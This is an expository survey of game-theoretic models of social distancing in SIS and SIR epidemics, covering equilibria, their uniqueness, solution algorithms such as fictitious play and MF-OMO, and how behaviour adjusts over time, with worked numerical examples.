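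Toxvaerd (2010), in *Recurrent Infection and Externalities in Prevention*, solved the same SIS game in continuous time, with HIV prevention as the main motivation. In its steady state, prevalence is c(ρ + γ)/[β(π − c)] and the loss from infection is (π − c)/(ρ + γ), where π is how much better it is to be healthy than ill at any moment. Setting π = 1 and ρ = (1 − δ)/δ gives the prevalence derived above. The losses also match once the discrete game's loss is discounted by one period, because infection in that game takes effect in the following period.

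Toxvaerd also finds the cost above which nobody distances, which is (β − γ)/(ρ + β) when π = 1 and agrees with the discrete result. The paper says that its general limit on costs, β/(ρ + β + γ), rules this outcome out, but this is not quite right. With the benchmark numbers and little discounting, the general limit is 0.73, but distancing stops at 0.63. At a cost of 0.7, which is within this limit, the formula for the mixed steady state gives an impossible 270 per cent of susceptible people going out.

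In Cho's model, people choose how many contacts to make, not just whether to distance, and each additional contact is worth less to them than the one before. Susceptible people reduce their contacts until the benefit of one more equals the added chance of infection multiplied by L. Their behaviour changes smoothly with prevalence, and they can all make the same choice instead of splitting into those who distance and those who don't. That split is necessary in the two-action game because what people lose by distancing and their risk of infection both change in proportion to how much they distance.

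### When the game has a final date

Cui and Koeppl's game starts with 60 per cent of people infected and ends after 50 periods, with no payoffs afterwards. They describe three stages in their computed solution. At first, prevalence is high enough that distancing is the better choice. Prevalence then falls to a level at which distancing and not distancing are equally good. Near the end, people no longer have any reason to distance.

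In the last period, an infection would take effect only after the game ends, so everybody goes out. One period earlier, an infection would cause one period of illness, and distancing is worthwhile only if prevalence is above c/β, or 62 per cent. The threshold rises towards the end because an infected agent has fewer periods left in which to be ill.

The continuous-time equations describe how distancing ends. Without discounting, and while people are indifferent, βIL stays equal to c and L changes at the rate γL − (1 − c). Any shortfall of L below its steady value of (1 − c)/γ therefore grows at rate γ, and prevalence rises in inverse proportion to L. Combining this with the epidemic equation gives the going-out share:

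h = (1 − c)I/[c(1 − I)]

This reaches 1 when I = c, so distancing fades out gradually and stops when the infected share of the population equals the cost of distancing. It cannot stop sooner, because if everyone began going out while the infected share was below c, the expected loss from going out would rise above c and people would want to distance again.

If the benchmark numbers are treated as rates, universal distancing lasts about 1.6 periods and lowers prevalence from 60 to 37 per cent. Prevalence stays very close to that level for most of the game. It passes 40 per cent about seven periods before the end and 50 per cent a little over three periods before, when the last people stop distancing. It is back at about 60 per cent by the final date. Guo and Laurière also ran the game for 100 periods. The extra time should mostly lengthen the flat middle stretch, because the final date's influence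 on L shrinks by about a quarter with each period further from it.

Prevalence moves less smoothly in the original game, which has discrete periods. Everyone distances in the first two periods, and since 30 per cent of infected people recover in each, prevalence drops to 42 and then 29 per cent, well below the threshold. Everyone then goes out, which raises it to 37.4 per cent, slightly above the threshold, so everyone distances again and it falls to 26 per cent. With exact best responses, prevalence overshoots the steady state instead of settling there. In Cui and Koeppl's approximate solution, people choose the better action more often but not always, which probably smooths out these jumps. Shorter periods would also make them smaller.

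The rush to go out at the end depends on the assumption that illness stops mattering at the final date. Suppose instead that the final date brings a free and perfect vaccine, but people already infected still have to recover. The loss from infection at that date is the full 1/γ, because a healthy person can no longer be infected. L rises as the date approaches, so more people distance. In the benchmark, the going-out share would fall from 59 to 23 per cent and prevalence from 37 to 18.5 per cent. Olson and Reluga's vaccine game has a similar pattern, with a lockdown before the vaccine arrives. Forecasting behaviour near the end of an epidemic therefore requires realistic assumptions about what follows.

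### Far-sighted and myopic people compared

When the game has no final date, looking ahead changes the threshold but not the form of the policy. Toxvaerd shows that everybody goes out when prevalence is below Î and distances when it is above, so people need to know only the current prevalence to decide. The paper calls this behaviour myopic. A myopic person whose fixed L equalled the steady-state loss would indeed behave the same way throughout the epidemic.

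However, the loss from infection, L, varies on the way to the steady state. When prevalence is above Î, healthy people distance and lose c in every period, as they do in the steady state, so L is already at its steady-state value. When prevalence is below Î, people give up less to stay healthy, so L is higher. In the benchmark, L is close to 3.3 at the start of an outbreak, the full loss from an average illness, and falls to 1.67 as the infection spreads. But prevalence rises proportionally faster than L falls, so the expected loss from going out still reaches c only at Î.

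Toxvaerd explains the apparent myopia by saying that people reconsider their choice at every moment and cannot commit to future prevention. This seems incomplete, because people in the game with a final date cannot commit either, yet the approaching end changes what they do. A better explanation is that, without a final date, nothing except prevalence changes over time. If people expect a vaccine, a new treatment or a change in the cost of distancing, a rule based only on current prevalence is no longer enough.

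A related approach, the dynamic population game, assumes people have less foresight. Hota describes a version with asymptomatic infection and several locations. Each person understands how an action today affects their own future health but assumes that prevalence and everyone's policy will stay constant, which is true in a stationary equilibrium. In Hota's version, recovery brings immunity, and nobody is infected in the stationary equilibrium. An SIS infection can persist, so people can still face a real choice about distancing in a steady state. *SIS Epidemic Propagation Under Strategic Non-Myopic Protection* (Maitra, Hota and Srivastava, 2023) applies the dynamic population approach to SIS infections, with far-sighted people choosing whether to protect themselves.

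Applying Hota's decision rule to the two-action game shows how little the assumption about foresight matters there. Suppose that people expect the current prevalence and going-out share to last for ever. The loss from infection is then

L = [1 − (1 − h)c]/(1 − δ + δγ + hδβI)

Substituting this into the condition for distancing, δβIL > c, cancels h and leaves I > Î. People who wrongly treat today's prevalence as permanent therefore switch at the same prevalence as people who foresee its whole course. The two groups would behave differently if there were a final date or an expected vaccine.

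Myopic people can be more or less cautious than far-sighted ones, depending on which loss they consider. In the benchmark, someone who counted the full expected loss from an illness, 3.3, would start distancing at a prevalence of 18.5 per cent, half the far-sighted threshold. Someone who counted only the next period of illness would use L = 1 and wait until prevalence reached 62 per cent.

The same calculation can be applied to the game of Satapathi and colleagues, in which distancing leaves a residual risk α. If an illness costs m per day, the far-sighted loss in a mixed steady state is, for patient people,

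L = [m − c/(1 − α)]/γ

In the example with c = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.15 and γ = 0.1, an L of 80 corresponds to losing 8 a day over a ten-day illness. Far-sighted people would put the loss from infection at 60, because a healthy person already loses 2 a day by distancing or taking risks. Prevalence would settle at 22 per cent instead of 17, and 29 per cent of susceptible people would distance instead of 40. With the same daily loss from illness, looking ahead does not change prevalence at recovery rates of 0.05, where everybody distances in the myopic version, or 0.13, where nobody does.

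The myopic calculation thus overstates L because it ignores the cost of staying healthy, and the size of the error depends on how c/(1 − α) compares with m. The error is a quarter of the full cost of illness in this example and half in Cui and Koeppl's. It would be only a few per cent for a serious disease and an effective, low-cost precaution.

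## When an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and how it is computed

Finding a steady state of the two-action game takes only a few lines of algebra. Finding an equilibrium for a whole epidemic is harder, because people's choices in each period depend on prevalence in every later period, and prevalence depends on their choices in every earlier one. It isn't obvious that such an equilibrium exists, or that it is unique.

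### Equilibrium as a fixed point

If everybody follows the same policy π, the epidemic equation gives a path of prevalence, and the Bellman equations give the policies that are best for one person facing that path. Guo and Laurière write Γ(π) for the set of these best responses. A mean-field Nash equilibrium is a policy that belongs to its own set of best responses, π ∈ Γ(π), and so is a fixed point of Γ.

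In the two-action game, infected people always go out, so a policy is a list of going-out probabilities for susceptible people, one for each period. For a game of 50 periods, the possible policies form a 50-dimensional cube with sides running from 0 to 1. Guo and Laurière, like Cui and Koeppl, prove that a fixed point exists by using Kakutani's theorem, which applies if:

- the set of policies is closed, bounded and convex, as a cube is;
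- every policy has at least one best response, which is true when there are finitely many states, actions and periods;
- any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, which is true because mixing equally good actions costs nothing;
- an action that is best against each of a sequence of policies is also best against their limit.

The last condition follows from continuity. In the SIS game, the probability of infection is βI, so a small change in behavior changes prevalence and payoffs only slightly. The condition could fail for an infection that spread only above some critical prevalence.

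Allowing randomised policies makes the set convex. If everyone had to make the same deterministic choice, the benchmark game would have no endemic steady state in equilibrium, because people would want to deviate from either choice.

*Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) extends the existence result to continuous time and to games without a final date, again assuming continuity. For steady states, though, a general existence theorem may establish only the equilibrium in which nobody is infected and everybody goes out, since that equilibrium always exists. Whether an endemic equilibrium exists depends on R0.

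### Why the usual uniqueness proof does not apply

The best-known condition for uniqueness is Lasry–Lions monotonicity, which has two parts. A person's chances of moving between states must not depend on what the rest of the population does. And if ν and ν′ are two different distributions of people over states and actions, with r(s, a, ν) the payoff to someone in state s who takes action a, then

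Σ [r(s, a, ν) − r(s, a, ν′)] [ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)] < 0

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Roughly, options become less attractive as more people choose them, as with a crowded road or beach.

To prove uniqueness, suppose two equilibria had different distributions. Nobody in the first would gain by switching to the policy of the second, and vice versa. Adding the two corresponding inequalities shows that the sum above, taken over all periods, is zero or positive, which contradicts the condition.

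This argument assumes that a policy gives a person the same chances of being in each state whichever equilibrium the others are playing. That assumption fails in an epidemic, since someone in the SIS game who always goes out falls ill more often when prevalence is high. The game also fails the inequality, because a person's payoff in any period depends only on their own health and action, which makes the sum exactly zero. Other people matter only through the risk of infection, which the condition doesn't allow for.

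Failing the condition does not mean that a game has several equilibria. It means that uniqueness needs another proof.

### One steady state, but sometimes several paths

The algebra is enough to prove that the two-action game has exactly one endemic steady-state equilibrium when R0 is above 1. In that equilibrium, some people distance if the cost of distancing is below the limit derived earlier, and nobody does otherwise.

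This leaves open how the population gets there, or what it does in a game that ends. The path need not be unique, even in a small example with the benchmark numbers (β = 0.81, γ = 0.3, c = 0.5, no discounting), only three periods, and 42.5 per cent of people infected at the start. As in the longer game, everybody goes out in the last period, and distancing in the period before it is worthwhile only if prevalence is above 62 per cent. Prevalence cannot get that high here, so only behaviour in the first period remains to be determined.

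| First-period behaviour of susceptible people | Prevalence in second period | Loss from infection L in second period | Expected loss from going out in first period | Cost of distancing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distance | 29.8% | 1.459 | 0.502 | 0.5 | Distancing |
| All go out | 49.5% | 1.299 | 0.447 | 0.5 | Going out |

Both rows are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, about 4 per cent of susceptible people go out and everyone is indifferent. There are three equilibria for any starting prevalence between about 42.3 and 49.1 per cent.

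The reason is that health is worth more when one is likely to keep it. If others distance today, prevalence will be lower tomorrow, so a person who avoids infection today will probably stay healthy and therefore has more reason to distance. Usually an opposing effect is stronger, because infection becomes rarer when others distance and there is less to avoid. But the risk in the first period depends on the initial prevalence, which nobody can change, so only the effect on the value of health remains.

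Of the two main equilibria, the one in which everyone distances in the first period is better for everyone, whether they start out healthy or infected. A person who starts out healthy has an expected loss of 0.74 in that equilibrium and 0.85 in the one in which everyone goes out.

The last three periods of any longer game have this structure, so the 50-period benchmark could also have several equilibria if prevalence were in the right range near the end. Shorter periods should narrow that range, since people's choices in one period would change prevalence less. Whether the continuous-time game with a final date has a unique path seems to be an open question.

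### A proof that works when nobody recovers

Olson and Reluga proved uniqueness for their game, in which infection is permanent and a perfect vaccine arrives on a known date. Their argument tracks the expected loss per unit of time from going out, which is prevalence multiplied by the loss from infection. People do best to lock down when this expected loss is greater than the loss from distancing, and to mix freely when it is smaller.

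Nobody recovers, so prevalence never falls. The loss from infection rises as the vaccine approaches, because a healthy person has less risk and less distancing ahead. The product of prevalence and this loss therefore rises throughout the game and can cross the cost of distancing only once. Olson and Reluga show that the lower this product starts, the longer the game must last. Each game length therefore determines exactly one starting value, which in turn determines exactly one path.

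In one example, a unit of time is how long an infected person takes to make one infectious contact. An infection is as bad as six units in lockdown, 2 per cent of people are infected at the start, and the vaccine arrives after six units. People mix freely for about 3.1 units, by which time about 32 per cent are infected, and then lock down for the remaining 2.9.

The first step of this proof fails for an SIS epidemic because prevalence falls when everyone distances. In the benchmark game, the expected loss from going out stays close to the cost of distancing most of the time instead of crossing it once. SIR epidemics have a similar difficulty because the risk rises and then falls. Olson and Reluga cite a 2025 proof of uniqueness for an SIR game with no final date, but it relies on different assumptions about costs, and they regard the general SIR case as unresolved.

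### When people want company

*Nash SIR* (McAdams, 2020) adds a reason for people to copy one another, since going out is less rewarding when everybody else is at home. The model is an SIR epidemic that ends with a vaccine, and people can carry the virus without knowing it. Three parameters describe the benefits of activity: a0 for what people can do at home, a1 for going out alone, and a2 for being with others.

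Consider the simplest case, with perfectly effective distancing and hardly anyone sick or recovered yet. If a share d of people stay at home, another person who stays at home gives up a1 + a2(1 − d). Let X be the expected loss from going out when nobody distances. Because unknowing carriers stay at home along with everyone else, the actual expected loss is (1 − d)X. Staying at home is better when

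(1 − d)(X − a2) > a1

If X is greater than a2, the left-hand side shrinks as more people stay at home, so people are content with their choices at only one level of distancing. If X is smaller than a2, the left-hand side is never positive and everyone goes out regardless. McAdams proves in general that each moment has one equilibrium in which everyone not yet sick behaves alike.

That result takes the harm from infection as given, but the harm depends on the rest of the epidemic. Different expectations about the future can therefore lead to different behaviour now, which can make those expectations come true. McAdams concludes that the same disease in the same population may have several equilibrium epidemics, and that political leaders may be able to influence which one occurs by coordinating people's expectations.

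McAdams finds all the equilibria by working backwards from the day the vaccine arrives. Each possible state of the epidemic on that day determines the harm from infection, which determines people's behaviour, which determines the state a moment earlier. If the path traced this way leads back to the actual starting state, it is an equilibrium. Each final state gives at most one equilibrium, so trying every final state finds them all. The method does not carry over directly to the two-action SIS game in continuous time, because many starting points lead to the same stretch of indifference and end at the same final prevalence, so one cannot infer the starting state from the final state.

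McAdams contrasts this with an SIR model by Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer, which has no gains from company and has a unique equilibrium path. The three-period SIS game suggests that multiple equilibria can arise without gains from company, at least when people can change their behaviour only once per period.

### Finite populations

In a finite population, one person's behaviour has a small effect on everybody else, so a mean-field equilibrium is not quite a Nash equilibrium, but it can still be an approximate one. A set of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain more than ε by switching, so when ε is small, people have little reason to switch.

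Cui and Koeppl's approximation theorem covers the SIS game with a final date. It requires only that payoffs and transition probabilities change continuously with the population's state. For any ε > 0, the mean-field policy is then an ε-Nash equilibrium in every sufficiently large population. Guo and Laurière's approximation theorem does not cover the SIS game.

The theorem covers only deviations to policies that depend on time and the person's own health, so it leaves out someone who watches local case numbers and adapts. It also gives no minimum population size. Cui and Koeppl did not check this numerically, because the finite game is too hard to solve.

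Equilibria of finite games, however, need not approach a mean-field equilibrium as the population grows. Doncel and colleagues identify a class of strategies for which they do, and give counterexamples outside it. They connect this failure with the folk theorem, which says that patient players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who stops cooperating. In a small village, everybody might keep distancing because they expect the others to give up if one person stops. In an infinite population, one person's stopping does not change the population's state, so nobody can react to it.

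When a mean-field game has several equilibria, some may also not be limits of exact Nash equilibria of the finite-population games. *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (2018) describes a game with two mean-field equilibria, one of which is a limit of approximate Nash equilibria but not of exact ones.

Finite populations also differ from the mean-field limit in that an SIS infection eventually dies out by chance and returns only if someone brings it in from outside. An endemic steady state is permanent only in the limit.

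How much this matters depends on prevalence. In the benchmark steady state, a population of 100 has about 37 infected people, and about 37 susceptible people go out at a risk of 30 per cent each. The chance that all the infected recover in one period and nobody else catches the disease is about 1 in 10^25. The infection can also die out gradually, which is more likely but still rare. If the cost of distancing is only 0.05, prevalence settles at about 2 per cent, and the chance that the infection dies out in a single period rises to about 5 per cent. Mean-field predictions are therefore least reliable where people distance enough to make the infection rare, unless the population is large.

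### Why repeated best responses can go round in circles

The definition of equilibrium suggests a simple way to compute one, which is to guess a path of prevalence, find the best response to it, compute the path that response would produce, and repeat with that path as the next guess. If the guesses converge, the result is an equilibrium.

In the benchmark game with 50 periods, suppose the first guess is that nobody distances. Prevalence then stays around 60 per cent, and the best response is to distance in every period except the last. If everyone does so, infections fall by 30 per cent per period, and the best response is to distance for three periods and go out for the other 47. If everyone does that, prevalence climbs back above 60 per cent, and the best response is to distance in all but five periods. The guesses keep swinging between too much distancing and too little. Cui and Koeppl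 ran this procedure for thousands of rounds without convergence.

Cui and Koeppl also prove that, in any finite game, the procedure is never a contraction unless it gives the same epidemic for every guess. A contraction brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed proportion each round, which guarantees convergence. But an ordinary best-response rule picks from a finite list of policies, so as the guessed path changes gradually, the chosen policy must jump at some point. Two almost identical guesses can then lead to very different epidemics. The procedure may still converge, but contraction does not guarantee it.

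One needs a way to tell how far a policy is from equilibrium even when a procedure has not settled. Exploitability is the most that one person could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the policy:

Exploitability(π) = max over π′ of J(π′; I^π) − J(π; I^π)

It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. If everyone in the benchmark game distances in every period but the last, one person could gain about 21 by going out once the infection is rare. A person's total loss in equilibrium is roughly 25, so this policy is far from equilibrium.

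### Smoother updates

*Damping* replaces only part of the old guess. The new guess is (1 − w) times the old path plus w times the path that the best response produces, with w between 0 and 1. Damping helps when the procedure overshoots, as it does when a higher guessed prevalence leads people to distance and so lowers the resulting prevalence. It doesn't help when people want to do what others do. In a one-period example by Guo and Laurière, a small increase in the number of people expected to choose an action leads to a larger increase in the number who choose it, so no amount of damping brings the guesses back to the balanced equilibrium. The indifferent equilibrium of the three-period SIS game is unstable in the same way.

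*Entropy regularisation* removes the jumps by making people choose better actions more often, but not always. With two actions and no prior preference for either, the probability of distancing is 1/(1 + e^(−x/η)), where x is the advantage of distancing over going out and η is a "temperature". At η = 0.07, a value Cui and Koeppl used, people distance 73 per cent of the time if distancing is better by 0.07, and 95 per cent if it is better by 0.21. The procedure is a contraction and converges to a unique solution if the temperature is high enough, and a solution is close to a true equilibrium if the temperature is low enough. There may be no temperature that meets both conditions.

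Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, prove a uniqueness result of this kind for steady states when the population has only a weak influence on transitions. In the two-action SIS game, this means β must be smaller than both γ and 1 − β. But the infection dies out if β is smaller than γ, so the theorem does not help with endemic infection. Akbaş and colleagues also report, from earlier work, that heavy regularisation biases the computed equilibrium.

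Cui and Koeppl reduce this bias with *prior descent*. They compute a regularised solution, use it as the default policy that the next round pulls people towards, and repeat. In the SIS game, this lowered exploitability to about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best result with a fixed default. These are about 0.3 and 1.1 per cent of a person's total loss, so a person would gain little by deviating from either solution.

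*Fictitious play* finds the best response to the average of earlier paths, so each new round changes the guess less than the one before. It converges in some games that satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity, but the SIS game does not satisfy this condition. Cui and Koeppl tried averaging the policies, the paths and both, and none reached an equilibrium in the SIS game. Averaging policies also generally does not reproduce the average of two epidemics, even when the policy is based on people's average behaviour in them. This is because new infections depend on the infected share multiplied by the share of people who are susceptible and going out.

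*Online mirror descent* never computes a full best response. In each round it:

1. works out the epidemic that the current policy produces;
2. calculates how good each action is for someone who follows that policy afterwards;
3. adds these values to a running total from earlier rounds;
4. sets the new policy by applying the softened choice rule to the totals.

If an action keeps doing better, its lead grows and its probability approaches 1. If the better action alternates from round to round, the differences partly cancel. The known convergence results assume monotonicity here too.

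### Equilibrium as a minimisation problem

*Mean-field occupation measure optimisation*, or MF-OMO, does not iterate between people's choices and the epidemic. It treats the path, the value of each state and the disadvantage of each action as unknowns, and adds up three kinds of error:

- how far the path departs from the epidemic equation;
- how far the values depart from the Bellman equations;
- how many people take inferior actions, weighted by how inferior those actions are.

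None of these errors can be negative, and their sum is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The problem is therefore to minimise this sum, for which standard optimisation methods are available. The method does not require monotonicity or a unique equilibrium.

Minimizing the total error can fail because the search may get stuck at a local minimum where the error is above zero. Guo and Laurière prove that a simple version, projected gradient descent, converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and its steps are small enough, but their theorem doesn't specify how close the start must be. The theorem's smoothness conditions hold in the SIS game, where the probability of infection is proportional to prevalence.

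Guo and Laurière compared these methods on Cui and Koeppl's SIS game, with horizons of 50 and 100 periods. They ran MF-OMO with three optimisers: projected gradient descent, Adam (which adapts its step size separately for each unknown) and its variant NAdam. For comparison, they ran online mirror descent, fictitious play and prior descent with several settings each. Every method started from the policy of choosing each action half the time, and they set the numbers of rounds to make total running times similar. They compared results by normalised exploitability, which is exploitability divided by its starting value.

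| Horizon | Methods that brought normalised exploitability below 0.01 | Fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 periods | MF-OMO with Adam | MF-OMO with Adam |
| 100 periods | MF-OMO with Adam, NAdam and projected gradient descent | MF-OMO with Adam |

By a rough calculation, the starting policy has an exploitability of about 5 in the 50-period game, so the 0.01 mark corresponds to about 0.05. Cui and Koeppl's result of 0.068 from prior descent was only slightly above that. MF-OMO's advantage in the SIS game therefore matters mainly to someone who needs a precise solution. The comparison also covers only one set of disease parameters, and other settings might have improved the slower methods.

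Low exploitability shows that a policy is close to being an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Guo and Laurière tested how the starting point affects which equilibrium MF-OMO finds, using a different game in which animals are safest with the herd and have at least three equally good places to gather. They ran MF-OMO from 20 random starting points around each of three equilibria. When the starting points were very close to an equilibrium, between 65 and 75 per cent of runs ended nearest to that equilibrium. When they were much further away, only 25 to 45 per cent did. Since even a three-period SIS game can have more than one equilibrium, a single run is not enough to show what a population would do.

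## How behaviour adjusts over time, and when it settles

Solvers such as fictitious play simulate the same epidemic repeatedly until nobody would want to change their behaviour, whereas people live through an epidemic once and adjust as they go by following the news or watching their neighbours. How they adjust determines whether they reach an equilibrium and how much infection they suffer on the way.

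### Three rules of adjustment

Suppose that each susceptible person reconsiders at random moments, r times a day on average. Let A = c − L(1 − α)βI be the advantage of going out over distancing, which is positive only below the indifference prevalence Î. Three rules are common:

- Best response: people who reconsider take the better action. This gives dh/dt = r[b − h], where b is 1 below Î, 0 above it, and anything in between at Î.
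- Replicator dynamics: people who reconsider look at another susceptible person at random, and may copy that person if the other action pays better. The chance of copying is proportional to the difference in payoffs, which gives dh/dt = rh(1 − h)A.
- Logit dynamics: people who reconsider choose the better action more often, but not always. This gives dh/dt = r[1/(1 + e^(−σA)) − h], where σ is the rationality parameter.

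Each rule combines with the SIS equation for prevalence to make a system of two equations.

The product h(1 − h) in the replicator equation is the chance that someone who distances looks at someone who goes out. Other individual rules lead to the same equation, which is why *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* (2026) uses it. In the logit rule, people choose either option with equal probability when σ = 0, and in effect choose the best response when σ is very large. Park, Certorio and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics*, interpret the rule as a best response by people who misjudge payoffs. If their errors follow a particular random distribution, the logit formula is exact, and 1/σ measures the size of the errors.

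The rules differ most when nearly everybody is doing the same thing. Suppose that the infection has gone, distancing costs 1 a day, people reconsider once a day and σ = 1. The equations give the time until half of the population is going out:

| Rule | If 1 in 100 goes out at first | If 1 in a million goes out at first |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.7 days | 0.7 days |
| Logit | 1.1 days | 1.2 days |
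| Replicator | 4.6 days | 13.8 days |

Imitation starts slowly because there is hardly anyone to copy. The logit rule never brings everybody to the better action. In this example, 27 per cent of people keep distancing indefinitely after the disease has died out.

### Why faster news can mean more infection

Theodorakopoulos and colleagues used the best-response rule in their computer-virus model, which has a third state, protected, in which nobody can catch the infection. Susceptible and protected people receive updates about prevalence at rate u and can switch between the two states at each update. People who recover from an infection become protected and stay so until they drop the protection after an update.

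Write S and P for the susceptible and protected shares. While prevalence is below Î, everyone who is protected drops protection at the next update, and no susceptible person takes it up:

dS/dt = −βSI + uP

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dP/dt = γI − uP

In a steady state with infection, the second equation gives S = γ/β and the third gives P = (γ/u)I. Since the three shares add up to 1,

I = (1 − γ/β)/(1 + γ/u)

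Equilibrium prevalence rises with the update rate. The susceptible share at equilibrium is γ/β at any update rate, because each case must infect exactly one other person on average. The rest of the population is either infected or protected, in proportion to how long each state lasts. Faster updates shorten protection, so more of these people are infected.

Since the model has no steady state above Î, the cost ratio c_P/c_I is a cap on this prevalence. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, the formula gives:

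| Average time between updates | Prevalence without a cap | Prevalence if Î is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 61% | 40% |
| 5 days | 44% | 40% |
| 10 days | 33% | 33% |
| 30 days | 17% | 17% |

At the cap, people are indifferent between keeping their protection and dropping it, and only some of those who receive an update drop it. With daily updates, prevalence stays at 40 per cent if 15 per cent of those who receive one drop their protection.

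Theodorakopoulos and colleagues call their result counterintuitive, but it depends heavily on the assumption that people are protected after every infection. This protection works like temporary immunity, and it ends when people receive news of the prevalence, which is always reassuring below Î. If people became susceptible on recovery, as in an ordinary SIS model, the update rate would not affect steady prevalence, which would be the smaller of Î and 1 − 1/R0. The assumption is reasonable for computers, since cleaning an infected device often includes installing security software. It is reasonable for human diseases only if people who have just been ill are unusually careful for a while.

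The same conclusion holds when people respond gradually to rising prevalence instead of switching behaviour at a threshold. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues prove that in both versions of the model the population cannot cycle for ever, although it may spiral towards its steady state.

More frequent updates also led to more infection in simulations based on records of real meetings. The records came from 41 Bluetooth devices, which participants at a conference carried for about 72 hours and which logged their contacts with one another. Each simulation started with one infected device, and infections lasted six hours on average. The simulations compared updates every 1, 6 and 24 hours on average, with thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Averaged over 30 runs, infection rose with more frequent updates, though the difference was smaller when the threshold was low. The result also held when some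 users had a threshold of 10 per cent and the others 90 per cent.

This is useful evidence that the result still holds when contact is uneven, since meetings were so rare at some times of day that the infection was dying out. But the simulation still assumed how people respond to news and that they are protected after recovery, so it isn't evidence about behaviour.

### When people imitate faster than the disease spreads

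In Satapathi and colleagues' game, the mixed steady state, in which only some susceptible people distance, is stable under replicator dynamics. They also examined what happens when behaviour changes much faster than prevalence, which they consider realistic now that people get news quickly from test results and social media.

To model infinitely fast behaviour, Satapathi and colleagues replace imitation with an immediate switch, so the transmission rate is β whenever prevalence is below Î and αβ whenever it is above. They prove that prevalence converges to the same levels as before. In the mixed case, it moves to Î and stays there, because it rises whenever it is below Î and falls whenever it is above. Engineers call this a sliding mode. The same equation could describe a government that imposes restrictions whenever prevalence passes a set level.

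In simulations of the imitation rule itself, by contrast, the population oscillated more when Satapathi and colleagues made imitation 10 and then 100 times faster in their worked example with γ = 0.1. Everybody distanced, prevalence fell below Î, everybody went out, and prevalence rose again.

The replicator equation shows why prevalence overshoots. Dividing it by h(1 − h) gives

d/dt ln[h/(1 − h)] = rA

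The going-out share can therefore return to an earlier value only if A has averaged zero in between, meaning that prevalence has averaged exactly Î. The speed r has no effect on this condition. Suppose that 30 per cent of people are infected, half of the susceptible are going out, and imitation is extremely fast. Almost everybody soon distances, and prevalence falls below the indifference level of 16.7 per cent after 14 days. By then almost nobody is still going out for others to copy, so people don't start going out again until about day 32, when prevalence is down to 9 per cent. Faster imitation makes this return more sudden, but not earlier.

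The immediate switch is thus a good approximation when people adjust quickly by best response, because they start to change their behaviour as soon as prevalence crosses Î. It approximates fast imitation poorly unless a few people always go out and a few always distance, so that others have examples of both behaviours to copy.

The swings die away, as can be shown with Dulac's criterion, a test that Theodorakopoulos and colleagues used for gradual responses. The test is to multiply both equations by a positive function and check whether the resulting flow shrinks every small area of possible states. If it does, no path can close into a loop. With the function 1/[Ih(1 − h)], the rate of change of area is −[h + α(1 − h)]β/[h(1 − h)], which is always negative. The population therefore reaches the mixed state from any start at which some people are infected and both kinds of behaviour are present.

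It may take a long time. The two eigenvalues at the mixed state add up to −γÎ/(1 − Î), or −0.02 in this example, however fast people imitate. Once the swings are small, they halve in size about every 69 days:

| Speed of imitation | Length of one small swing | Time for swings to halve |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original equations | 51 days | 69 days |
| 10 times faster | 16 days | 69 days |
| 100 times faster | 5 days | 69 days |

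The swings shrink at a rate proportional to Î/(1 − Î), so they last longest where people tolerate little infection. If L were ten times higher, Î would be 1.7 per cent and the swings would take more than two years to halve.

Waves of this kind also occur when recovery brings immunity. *Oscillatory dynamics in the dilemma of social distancing* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2020) combined an SIR epidemic with a form of imitation and found waves of infection around the indifference prevalence, which stopped once enough people were immune. Faster and more rational responses tended to increase the total number of infections, because more people were still infected at the point when immunity became widespread enough to stop further growth. An SIS epidemic has no such point, and its average prevalence over any complete swing is Î at every speed of imitation.

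### When behaviour changes slowly

If prevalence adjusts much faster than behaviour, it stays close to the endemic level for the current amount of distancing, and the two change gradually together. *Herd Behaviors in Epidemics* (2021) finds a similarly smooth approach to equilibrium when people play best responses. Distancing rises if people start out careless and falls if they start out cautious, until nobody wants to change.

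Under imitation, the last stage of the approach to equilibrium is free of swings only if the disease is very fast. In the example with γ = 0.1, it must run more than about 150 times faster than the original equations assume. Satapathi and colleagues saw a smooth approach at 10,000 times the original speed, an overshoot at 100 times, and oscillation at the original speed.

A more worrying case begins with so much distancing that the infection is disappearing. As people slowly relax, they pass the point at which the infection can spread again, which in this example is when a third of susceptible people go out. There is no noticeable rise at first, because prevalence has become tiny and its growth rate is close to zero. Satapathi and colleagues call this a bifurcation delay.

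The delay can be calculated in the same way as the delay in imitation. Suppose that 10 per cent of susceptible people are going out at first. When few people are infected, prevalence grows at a rate of 0.075h − 0.025, where h is the share going out. Prevalence returns to its starting level only when this rate has averaged zero, which happens when about 65 per cent are going out, almost twice the safe share. If the disease is very fast, prevalence then jumps to about 19 per cent, above its final level. A long period of low case numbers while people relax is therefore weak evidence that relaxing is safe. In a small population, though, the infection might die out during the delay.

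### Can less rationality end an epidemic?

Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, compared logit and replicator dynamics. They found that when R0 is between 1 and 2, an infection that persists among rational people can die out among less rational people.

In their model, a share x of the whole population complies with health advice, and compliance stops transmission, so

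dI/dt = β(1 − x)I(1 − I) − γI

People meet in pairs, and each person's payoff depends on both people's actions. There is one set of payoffs for a population without infection and another for a population in which everybody is infected. At prevalence I, the actual payoffs are a weighted average of the two, with weights 1 − I and I. Only the gain from not complying matters for people's choices. In the first simulation it is:

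| | Other person complies | Other person does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody infected | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Everybody infected | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Maitra and colleagues assume that both numbers in the first row are positive, since precautions have no benefit when there is no disease.

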